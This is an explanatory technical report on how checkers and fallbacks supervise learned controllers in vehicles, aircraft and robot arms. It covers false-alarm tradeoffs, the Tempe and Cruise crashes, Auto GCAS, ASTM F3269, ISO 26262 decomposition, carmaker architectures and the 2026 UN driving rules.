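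A simple calculation shows when a checker prevents more accidents than it causes. Let D be the number of accidents per hour that the primary controller would cause alone, c the checker's coverage, F the number of false alarms per hour and r the chance that a false alarm causes an accident. The checker reduces the number of accidents if

cD > rF

Suppose the primary controller would cause one accident in 10,000 hours and the checker prevents 90% of such accidents. With 0.36 false alarms an hour, the checker also brakes needlessly 3,600 times in those 10,000 hours. The checker reduces accidents overall only if fewer than 1 in 4,000 false alarms causes an accident. If the primary controller improves to one accident in 100,000 hours, the limit becomes 1 in 40,000. A false-alarm rate that was acceptable for a poor controller may therefore be too high for a good one.

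The formula counts all accidents equally, but a minor rear-end collision is usually less serious than hitting a pedestrian. A checker could therefore be worthwhile even if it slightly increased the total number of accidents.

### Braking for nothing

Needless braking is most dangerous when another car is following closely. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 20 metres apart, and a false alarm makes the front car brake at 8 m/s². If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then also brakes at 8 m/s², the cars collide about 2.4 seconds after the front car starts braking, with a speed difference of 12 m/s (43 km/h). If the front car brakes at 4 m/s² instead, the driver behind can still stop in time by braking at 8 m/s².

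Gentler braking makes false alarms safer, but here it also doubles the stopping distance when the hazard is real. A checker can reduce this tradeoff by braking gently for distant hazards and hard only for close ones, but a ghost object that suddenly appears close to the car will still trigger hard braking.

Simulations can hide the harm from false alarms. The Mosaic results count only collisions that the benchmark classes as the automated car's fault, which would normally exclude those where it is hit from behind. Simulated drivers may also react faster and more consistently than people do.

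Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the checker less sensitive, but it will then miss more hazards. They can also require several alarms in a row before the car reacts. This filters out brief errors, though not a ghost object that lasts for a second. At ten checks a second, waiting for a third alarm delays the reaction by 0.2 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 m/s travels 4 metres. In one AutoAgent0 test, an uncertainty monitor needed three consecutive warnings before it could intervene. The warning did not last that long, and the car hit a pedestrian.

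### Sharing the checker's free space

Another way to reduce false alarms is to give the primary controller information about what the checker will accept. *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*, by Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević, describes such a design, developed by researchers at Mälardalen University in Sweden and the TTTech companies.

Each channel uses its own sensor data to calculate the free space, the area where the car can drive without hitting anything. The checker accepts a trajectory only if all of it lies within the checker's free space. It raises false alarms because its simpler perception estimates the positions and sizes of objects less precisely. For example, the primary controller may plan to pass 0.8 metres from a parked van, while the checker's estimate of the van extends 1 metre too far into the road. The trajectory then overlaps the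 estimated van by 0.2 metres, so the checker rejects it.

In the new design, the checker sends its estimate of free space to the primary controller before the controller plans. The controller plans only within the area that is free in both estimates, so it passes the van at least 0.2 metres farther out and the checker accepts the trajectory. Sharing the estimate should not make the controller less safe, because the checker's data can only remove space from the controller's estimate.

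Mehmed and colleagues used k-induction to prove that this prevents false alarms in an abstract model of the system. This method involves proving first that a property holds in the first k states of every run, and then that whenever it holds for k consecutive states, it also holds in the next. The property therefore holds throughout runs of any length.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The primary controller, the checker's perception and the part that compares the trajectory with the free space fail independently, and only one of them fails at a time.
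- If the comparing part fails, it outputs nothing, and a backup takes over.
- The two channels exchange data in time, so the controller plans with the same free space that the checker uses.
- If both channels work correctly, the area they share always contains a usable trajectory.

The last assumption is hard to meet. If the checker estimates that a parked van completely blocks a narrow street, no path remains and the car stops. The proof treats this as a checker failure, so it does not count against the result. The model contains no real sensors or roads and leaves missed hazards to other safety measures, so the proof shows that the exchange of information works logically, but not how many false alarms a car would have.

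Sharing also has a drawback in normal driving. A ghost object in the checker's data no longer causes a rejection if the controller can drive round it, but the car may change lanes for no reason. Sharing also requires the controller to take the checker's free space as an input, which many end-to-end models cannot do.

### Tempe, 2018

Fear of false alarms influenced the design of the Uber test car involved in the first fatal collision between an automated car and a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* describes the accident, which happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The car, a modified Volvo, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

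The system first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. According to the NTSB, it classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a cyclist. Each time the classification changed, the system ignored her earlier positions when it predicted her path, so it never predicted that she would cross in front of the car.

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

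After the delay, the car braked up to those limits only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking as hard as it could to lessen the impact. In Tempe, the system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, so the delay left only 0.2 seconds. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A rough calculation shows how much the delay and limits affected the impact speed. It assumes the car was travelling at 18 m/s (40 mph) when the system recognised the emergency. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² at once, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 10 mph. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could increase, the impact speed would have been about 31 mph. After the one-second delay, braking within that limit could hardly have slowed the car.

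The car also had Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could have acted as a second channel. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving. The NTSB found that this removed a layer of protection because Uber had not fully replaced the functions of Volvo's systems.

Uber relied on the operator as the remaining safeguard, but she was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for most of the last 6 seconds before the collision. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. After the accident, Uber made the Volvo's safety systems available during automated driving, changed its own software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and allowed the software to brake up to its limit even when a collision was unavoidable.

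### San Francisco, 2023

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. A manoeuvre intended to make the taxi safe after the collision then injured her further.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's behaviour. The software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it tried to pull over out of traffic. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached 7.7 mph before stopping again.

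The safe response here was to stay still, although pulling over can be sensible after a minor side impact because a stationary car in a traffic lane may cause another collision. A checker that looked only for obstacles ahead could have accepted the manoeuvre, since the road may have been clear. To reject it, the checker would have needed to detect the person under the car, or apply a rule against moving after a collision until the system had located the person. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after similar collisions.

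## How is cross-checking used in aircraft and robots?

The Cruise taxi could have avoided the second injury by staying where it was. An aeroplane in flight can't stop, because it needs forward speed to stay in the air. A factory robot arm can stop within a fraction of a second and stay stopped for as long as necessary. Machines also differ in how many moving things are around them and in how accurately engineers can predict their motion.

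| Machine | Where a fallback can leave it | What moves nearby | How predictable its motion is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | stopped, preferably out of traffic | many road users, often within metres | good, if the grip estimate is right |
| Aeroplane | flying level or in a circle | usually little, and far away | good in normal flight |
| Factory robot arm | stopped | people, sometimes within reach | very good until it touches something |
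| Household robot | stopped, perhaps holding something | people, pets and loose objects | poor during contact |

Hobbs and colleagues write that a fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear air instead of stopping, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. A drone that takes off vertically can stop, as a car can. Circling is only temporary, since the aircraft will run out of fuel unless a pilot or another system lands it.

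### Command and monitor computers

Airliners used second channels for cross-checking long before anyone proposed learned controllers for them. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers move the control surfaces in response to the pilot's stick. Airbus uses flight-control computers with two halves, each with its own processor and software. The command half calculates how far to move a surface, such as the elevator on the tail, and moves it. The monitor half makes its own calculation. If the results differ by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over.

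Suppose the command half of a flight computer calculates an elevator angle of 9 degrees and the monitor half calculates 4. The comparison doesn't show which half is right, but that doesn't matter because another computer can take over.

Comparing answers works well for elevator angles, though poorly for trajectories, because the specification defines one correct angle for a given stick position, speed and flight condition. The pair can catch a processor fault and some software bugs, but not a mistake in the specification or a wrong airspeed that reaches both halves. If a learned controller replaced the command half, the monitor half would have no specification from which to calculate the right answer.

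### Run-time assurance

For a learned controller, aviation engineers use a checker and a fallback, an approach they call run-time assurance. In design-time assurance, by contrast, engineers verify each part before the aircraft flies. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) sets out the run-time approach for drones. The standard applies to any "complex function", meaning one that engineers have not developed to accepted aviation standards, whether or not it is learned.

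The standard requires four trustworthy parts around this function. An input manager tests incoming data for errors and inconsistencies. A safety monitor, the checker, decides which function should have control. A recovery function serves as the fallback, and a switch passes on commands from the function the monitor selects.

The monitor has two limits. The aircraft must never cross the outer limit, and reaching the inner one triggers the fallback. Suppose a drone must stay within 500 metres of its base. It flies outwards at 15 m/s, and its fallback needs half a second to take over and then brakes at 3 m/s². The drone travels 45 metres before it stops, so the monitor must trigger the fallback by 455 metres. If a tailwind reduces the braking to 2 m/s², the drone needs 64 metres to stop, and the inner limit has to move in to 436 metres. ASTM allows limits that change during flight in this way,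 but warns that they may be imprecise and need a safety margin.

Engineers also have to work out where the arrangement protects the aircraft at all. If M₁, M₂ and so on are the conditions in which each monitor works, and R₁, R₂ and so on are those in which each fallback works, the protected region is

(M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …)

The standard's term for this region is "coverage", which here doesn't mean the share of accidents that a checker prevents. Suppose a drone's only monitor works by day and its only fallback is a parachute that needs 40 metres of height. The drone may then fly only by day and above 40 metres. To fly lower, it needs another fallback. The formula is a minimum condition, because a monitor and a fallback can work in the same place but handle different failures. For example, a monitor that detects when a drone leaves its permitted area won't detect that it is about to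 hit a crane.

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped draft the standard, say that the checker and fallback have to meet the safety level the primary controller would otherwise have needed. If a controller's failure could destroy the aircraft, engineers must develop its checker to the most demanding level, but they may then be able to update the controller with little recertification. ASTM also says that designers should not use the method to make up for a poor controller.

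Nagarajan and colleagues give the example of an autopilot that keeps learning in flight. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, a conventional recovery function takes over, and the pilot can disengage both. In another example, a cargo drone ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, to avoid flying over a town.

Engineers at Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, demonstrated cross-checking with an aircraft moving on the ground. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a neural network that steers by estimating the position of the runway's centre line from camera images. Three conventional monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the line, one using GPS, one using conventional image processing and one using inertial sensors. The system relies on whichever estimate is best at the time.

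The checker can order the aircraft to slow down or halt. It predicts where the aircraft would stop, because an aircraft still on the runway may run off it while braking. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some needless halts. Such halts are a problem on a runway because another aircraft may be about to land.

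To provoke errors, the engineers trained a network only on morning images and tested it in the afternoon, when the light was different. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no success or false-alarm rates, so the demonstration shows that the method can work but not how reliably. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data, but the system uses it only to decide when to return to normal speed.

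### Pulling up at the last moment

The best evidence from operational use comes from a system that checks human pilots, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to fly into the ground, which can happen even in a working aircraft if the pilot loses consciousness, becomes disoriented or concentrates too hard on a target.

The system repeatedly predicts what would happen if it began a recovery now. On the F-16, the recovery is always the same: roll until the wings are level, then pull up at 5g. The system compares the predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. The recovery is still possible if

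z(t) − g(t) > b for every time t during the manoeuvre

where z is the aircraft's predicted altitude, g is the height of the ground below it and b is a safety buffer. When the prediction no longer meets this condition, the system takes control. It returns control as soon as the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

A simplified example shows how late it can act. An aircraft is diving at 30 degrees over flat ground at 200 m/s. If it takes one second to roll level and begin to pull up, it loses 100 metres of height in that time. Pulling up takes about another 130 metres, so the recovery must begin at least 230 metres above the ground. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, it must begin at least about 650 metres above the ground.

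Acting much earlier would be safer in a real emergency, but it would also interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose. A 1995 study that Hobbs and colleagues describe therefore measured when pilots would act for themselves. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles, began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting, and then rated the timing and their anxiety. The researchers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the 30-degree dive, that leaves a window between about 230 and 380 metres.

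The developers ranked their requirements in an unusual order: do no harm, do not interfere, then prevent collisions. The system does not act during landing or aerial refuelling, if the aircraft is too slow for the recovery manoeuvre, or if a subsystem it depends on has failed. For example, a navigation fault must not make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, switch the system off, or choose a setting with smaller buffers for very low flying.

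This order gives up some protection, but pilots might otherwise have rejected the system. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. It would then prevent no crashes, like Volvo's emergency braking in the Uber car, which had also been switched off.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

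The system entered service in late 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that it has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, and states that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions. The saves are strong evidence that the system works because several involved pilots who could not have recovered unaided, but neither organisation reports how often it intervened needlessly.

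Auto GCAS has an easier task than a checker on a car. Hills don't move and the map already shows where they are, so the system doesn't have to recognise anything with a camera. Engineers also know how an F-16 responds to a 5g pull.

Collisions between aircraft are harder to prevent than collisions with the ground because the other aircraft can turn. In 2017, the developers successfully tested a combined system to prevent both. The mid-air part considers nine possible manoeuvres instead of one, and needs data on the other aircraft's movements. AFRL reported that the combined system could not enter service because it lacked a suitable encrypted data link for exchanging positions and speeds. Even with such a link, the system would protect an aircraft only from others that shared their data.

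### Learned agents in the X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. In December 2022, learned agents began flying it in a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In September 2023, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

The X-62A was built to imitate other aircraft, so it already had a system that could disconnect experimental software, such as the agents, at preset flight limits and restore the normal controls. Safety pilots on board could also disconnect the agents at any time, and DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a small number of flights with specially trained pilots watching. An airliner or a delivery drone would need a checker that works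 without such pilots.

### What aviation regulators accept

Civil regulators are much more cautious. They sort aircraft functions by the harm a failure could cause, from level A (catastrophic) to level E (no effect on safety). In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer compare the approaches of EASA, the European regulator, and the FAA, its US counterpart.

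EASA is writing general rules first. It will initially accept learned components only below levels A and B, and only if their training is supervised and finished before they enter service. The FAA works case by case. In one early project, it agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to show that a small neural network met the requirements. The network suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore the suggestion, so the network is at level D.

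A joint European and US standard is also under development. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected its first edition in mid-2026 and report that it will cover only levels C and D, because the working group could not agree on guidance for A and B. A learned controller that flew an airliner would normally fall into level A or B.

EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its replies by September. A second proposal will apply the rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA also published draft guidance on systems that operate with little or no human intervention (EASA, 2026). The draft also covers reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error.

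Adding a checker is not yet a general way around these limits. EASA is considering run-time monitors as one possible source of evidence, and F3269 describes how to build them. Even if a monitor follows the standard, the regulator must still accept the evidence for each aircraft before it can fly.

### Keeping a robot arm away from people

A factory robot arm can stop, so its checker mainly has to decide when. One common method is speed-and-separation monitoring, in which the arm slows or stops as a person approaches. The international specification ISO/TS 15066 gives a formula for the smallest permitted distance between them. In slightly simplified form, it is

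S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system needs to react, T_s is the time the robot then needs to stop, and B is the distance it covers while stopping. C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions.

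Suppose a person walks towards the arm at 1.6 m/s, the value the specification assumes when nobody has measured the speed. The arm moves towards the person at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3. With C at 0.2 metres and Z at 0.1, the distances are

0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 1.19 metres

More than half of this is the distance the person walks before the robot stops. If the arm slows to 0.25 m/s and brakes just as hard, it stops in 0.075 seconds, and the minimum permitted distance falls to about 0.6 metres. The checker can therefore let the arm keep working slowly as someone approaches, and stop it only if they come within that distance.

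This check can treat anything that enters the area as a person, so it doesn't need a learned detector. A passing trolley may stop the arm unnecessarily, but that usually delays production by only a few seconds. On a motorway or in low-level flight, the same mistake could cause an accident.

A mobile robot needs more room because it takes longer to stop. The warehouse robot in Or's example needs 0.95 metres, including its margin, to stop for a pallet. A person walking towards it covers another 1.6 metres in the one second the robot takes to react and stop, so the robot would have to start braking when the person was 2.55 metres away.

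### Robots that follow instructions

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink", into robot movements. A distance check can limit where the arm goes, however the model chose the movement. To allow for uncertainty, Or suggests that the check accept a movement only if it would be safe in every situation consistent with the sensor data. If the warehouse robot measures 1.1 metres of free space and the error could be 0.1 metres, at least 1.0 metre is clear and the robot may proceed. If the error could be 0.2 metres, as little as 0.9 metres may be clear, so the robot must slow down or stop.

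Or's review covers control barrier functions and other filters that correct a movement as little as possible. These filters work only if engineers can express the movement, the situation and the safety limits in a form the filter can calculate with. Distance is easy to express this way, but much of what a household robot does is not.

The first difficulty is that a gripper must touch objects to pick them up, so the checker cannot keep it 10 centimetres from everything. The checker has to allow contact with the right object and limit the force. The right limit depends on the object. A grip firm enough to hold a full glass bottle will crush a paper cup, and a gentle one may let the bottle slip. An object's weight, stiffness and slipperiness are hard to judge from an image, and the robot may be able to measure them only after it has started to lift.

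Stopping is also a less reliable fallback once the robot is holding something. An arm can freeze harmlessly when its gripper is empty, but if it freezes while pouring boiling water, the water keeps pouring. If it opens its gripper, it drops the kettle. A safe fallback might be to tilt the kettle upright and put it down, which requires the robot to know what it is holding and where there is a clear surface.

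Many household hazards depend on what the objects are and who is nearby, as well as on how the robot moves. Moving a knife across a kitchen may be safe when the robot is putting the knife in a drawer and dangerous when it is handing the knife to a toddler, even if the arm follows the same path at the same speed. Two cleaning products can each be safe to pour but release a poisonous gas when mixed. Engineers can write a rule for each case they think of, but the checker then has to recognise toddlers, knives and bleach, which probably requires another learned model.

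Therefore, Or proposes several separate tests, all of which a movement must pass before a robot makes it. They check whether the instruction is acceptable, the picture of the scene is reliable, the movement is physically safe, it will stay safe for the next few seconds, and the site's rules allow it. Or found no line of research that provides all of these tests.

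## What do carmakers use, and what do the rules require?

Cars that pair a learned controller with a second system are already on public roads. Waymo, NVIDIA and Mobileye have each published an outline of such a design, but much less about the details that determine how well it works.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, describes one large learned model behind its driverless taxis. One part merges camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another part, a vision-language model, handles scenes that need interpretation, such as a burning vehicle on a road whose lanes are still clear. A third part predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. A separate onboard validation layer then verifies those trajectories.

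Waymo trains its model end to end, but the model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in a form that other software can use. Waymo gives safety validation as one reason for this. With these outputs, the checker can inspect more than it could with a pure end-to-end model.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes an independent, "AI-based" layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer is meant to stop any trajectory that breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo built it partly with reinforcement learning, so at least some of it is probably learned. Engineers can't verify a learned part the way they could verify the 32-line lidar check.

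It is also unclear how independent the layer is. According to the December account, the model that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the layer relies on those signals, it could miss the same pedestrian that the model misses. Waymo does not say whether the layer has its own perception, which of its tests are fixed rules, or what the car does after the layer rejects a trajectory.

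The school-bus incident in Austin, in which a remote agent gave the car a wrong answer, happened a month after Waymo described the layer. If the layer was running, it did not stop the car from passing the bus. It may have lacked the relevant rule, accepted the agent's answer or failed to detect the bus's signals.

### NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz

NVIDIA supplies the driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. The car is at Level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, so the driver must supervise it all the time. Ali Kani, NVIDIA's head of automotive at the time, told Quartz that people cannot trust the CLA to drive alone. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions but can ask a person to take over. A Level 4 car doesn't need anyone to take over within the conditions it was designed for.

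In the CLA, an end-to-end model does the main driving while a "classical" stack of more conventional driving programs runs in parallel. NVIDIA says the classical stack provides redundancy and safety guardrails. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the redundancy covers sensing, planning and execution. The classical stack has its own perception and planning software, according to NVIDIA, so it could serve as a fallback as well as a checker.

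Public accounts differ on how control passes between the two:

- The car chooses between two paths. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports an explanation by NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the end-to-end model's.
- The classical stack blocks forbidden actions. The technology writer Ksenia Se, who rode in the car with Kani, gives the example of a right turn at a red light where the law forbids it. The end-to-end model might see a gap in the traffic and propose the turn, and the classical stack would block it.
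- The classical stack is a fallback. Counterpoint Research describes a rule-based algorithm that runs in parallel for safety.

One design could do all three, but they can lead to different decisions. Suppose the end-to-end model plans to pass a cyclist with 1.2 metres to spare, while the classical stack plans to wait behind. A checker with a limit of 1 metre would let the car pass. A selector that compares the two paths might choose to wait, depending on how much weight it gives to comfort. NVIDIA has not disclosed the weights, the limits or how quickly the car can switch. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of NVIDIA's system, and this may make the decision.

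RoboHorizon also reports that everything runs on a single chip, so a failure of that chip could stop both stacks and leave only the driver to control the car. NVIDIA's planned Level 4 design has two computers, 14 cameras, nine radars and a lidar so that the car can continue after one of them fails.

Se found that the CLA drove smoothly but sometimes hesitated or braked for nothing. She does not report which stack caused this.

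### Mobileye, Tesla, Wayve and Chinese carmakers

Mobileye says it uses a primary-guardian-fallback (PGF) design, in which a guardian selects whether the car follows the primary system or the fallback. According to Mobileye, both are complete driving systems that can generate a trajectory, so the trip need not end when the guardian rejects the primary's trajectory. Mobileye does not give the guardian's criteria for a safe trajectory.

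Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are instead developing end-to-end networks, and Tesla uses cameras alone, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. This description of how the cars drive leaves open whether other software, such as automatic emergency braking, can still override the network.

The Chinese carmakers BYD and Geely have adopted Hyperion, NVIDIA's reference design for a car's computers and sensors, for their Level 4 programmes. This doesn't show how they will check their driving software, because a company can use Hyperion with another developer's driving model. For example, NVIDIA reports that Uber plans robotaxis in Munich that combine Hyperion with AI from Autobrains.

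### The argument over a single model

Supporters of end-to-end driving argue that a modular system discards information too early. Its planner receives a list of objects that leaves out the ambiguity in the original images. A simple checker has the same weakness, so it may overrule a decision that the model based on better information.

Cost is another argument against separate rules for every car and country. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says the company wants to spread its costs over one large model that adapts quickly to each customer's needs. Separate rules would make this harder.

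The benefit of a check also shrinks as the model improves, while its false alarms continue.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads onboard software at Waymo, replies that even the best AI models hallucinate and that a car cannot undo a mistake. He told Axios that Waymo tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale of its operations.

Mobileye adds that a model trained to imitate people will also learn their bad habits. Many drivers roll through stop signs, for example, so more driving data may only reinforce the mistake. A rule that requires a full stop would catch it. Developers can also remove bad examples from the training data, as NVIDIA does, but they have to find them first.

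The dispute remains unresolved. Waymo has not published the comparison behind Thirumalai's claim. It reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, but that figure covers the whole service and doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes. Axios also points out that the standards Waymo wants would favour Waymo because of its head start.

NVIDIA uses an end-to-end model as its main driver and Waymo trains its model end to end, so the two sides disagree less than the argument suggests. Most arguments for a single model are objections to letting hand-written modules drive the car. Those objections are much weaker against a separate check that seldom intervenes, provided its false alarms are rare enough.

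### What outsiders can check

None of these companies appears to have published how often its checker rejects a command, how many rejections are false alarms or how many crashes the checker has prevented, so outsiders can't tell whether these checkers prevent many crashes or none.

The closest figures are targets rather than measured results. *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, illustrates NVIDIA's evaluation method with the example of a car that may brake hard for no reason at high speed at most once in 10,000 hours.

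Outside assessments provide some assurance about the cars and the development process, but they don't measure how well one stack catches the other's mistakes. The safety programme Euro NCAP named the CLA its best performer of 2025 after testing crash protection and features such as automatic emergency braking. The inspection company TÜV Rheinland assessed NVIDIA's driving software against UN requirements for complex electronics. It also reviewed the plans for managing and testing safety for NVIDIA's Level 4 system.

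### Integrity levels and how engineers split them

ISO 26262 is the main international safety standard for vehicle electronics and their software. As Salako and Muhammad explain, engineers rate each hazardous event on severity (how badly people could be hurt), exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous) and controllability (how easily the people involved could avoid the harm). The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development. Events that rank below A need only ordinary quality management (QM).

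For hazards that receive a level, the scales run from 1 to 3 for severity, 1 to 4 for exposure and 1 to 3 for controllability, with higher numbers for worse cases. Adding the three numbers gives the same result as the standard's table. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM.

A fault that steers a car out of its lane at motorway speed could cause fatal injuries (3), and driving at that speed is common (4). If an attentive driver would normally correct the steering in time (2), the total is 9 and the level is C. In a driverless car, nobody can correct it (3), so the total is 10 and the level is D.

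Developing a complex system to level D is expensive, so the standard lets engineers split the requirement between two parts. This is called decomposition. If QM counts as 0 and levels A to D count as 1 to 4, the parts must add up to the original level. For a level D requirement, the options are:

| Split | Possible use |
|---|---|
| D + QM | a checker and fallback at D, with a primary controller at QM |
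| C + A | a main channel at C, with a simpler one at A |
| B + B | two channels of different design, both at B |

In the steering example, the requirement might be that no command may unintentionally take the car out of its lane. With the D + QM split, engineers apply level D to the checker, the switch and the fallback. They can develop the learned controller under ordinary quality management and update it more freely. The split formalizes the idea behind Simplex and doer/checker designs.

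The split is valid only if the two parts are sufficiently independent and each can meet the safety requirement on its own. Engineers must look for faults that could spread from one part to the other and for causes that could disable both. They must still integrate and test the combination to level D. If both parts run on one chip, engineers must show that the chip keeps the parts isolated from each other and that some other measure covers a failure of the whole chip. NVIDIA's operating system, for example, includes a software layer that isolates safety-critical functions from faults elsewhere.

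This method suits component faults because engineers can estimate how often a chip fails and trace what two chips share, such as a power supply. At level D, the usual hardware target is less than one dangerous random failure in 100 million hours.

Software has no such failure rate. Its integrity level determines how strictly engineers must specify, review and test it, but a pedestrian detector has no complete specification to test against. Its level therefore doesn't show how often it misses a pedestrian. Two detectors developed to level B don't together meet level D, because both may miss the same object, such as an overturned trailer, even when the hardware works correctly.

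A level D checker can also give the wrong result on the road if its code correctly applies a rule that doesn't suit the situation.

### Standards for systems that work as built

ISO 21448, often called SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers functional insufficiencies. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger one, such as low sun that hides a pedestrian from a camera. They then improve the system or restrict where it may drive, test the result and keep monitoring it on the road. In NVIDIA's example, perception must be reliable enough that the car seldom fails to detect a pedestrian in its path.

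SOTIF has no equivalent of the integrity levels, so it has no rule that lets two weaker detectors count as one strong one. Developers have to set and justify a target for the remaining risk. A checker can help them meet the target, but they need evidence of how much it helps.

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI, including its training and test data. UL 4600, an American standard, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. These documents leave the choice of architecture to the developer, and none of them requires a separate checker.

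A newer document, ISO/TS 5083 (2025), gives guidance on designing, testing and operating Level 3 and 4 systems. According to BSI, the British standards body, the document exempts systems that were in use or under development when it was published.

### The United Nations rules

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving systems. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that countries approved identical rules in separate votes under two agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, members recognise one another's approvals, so a car approved in one country can be sold in the others. More than half of its 62 members took part, and the vote was unanimous. The United States, China and Canada do not belong to that agreement. They were among 13 countries that voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't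 include mutual recognition.

The 1958 version, Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the 62 members that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months. Blocking it would take 13 objections by the end of January 2027, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote.

Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk, let auditors examine how they manage safety, and monitor the cars in use. According to a meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the rules rely more on these measures and the safety case than on strict tests with pass marks.

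The rules do not appear to require a separate checker. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an amendment, proposed two weeks before the vote, on how manufacturers should describe their system's response to failures. The response could be a fallback, redundancy, diverse systems or removal of the automated function. A checker is therefore one way for a manufacturer to support its case. A company that relies on a single end-to-end model can also apply, but must show that the model is safe enough without a check.

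Assisted driving systems fall outside the new rules, so they don't apply to the Mercedes CLA at Level 2.

Requirements for end-to-end systems may come later. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN working group identify the problems these systems raise and then consider amendments. Japan's concerns include how hard it is to see how the model makes decisions, whether engineers can reproduce a failure, and how investigators would find the cause of an accident. Japan also lists advantages, such as flexible responses to traffic and less need for detailed maps.

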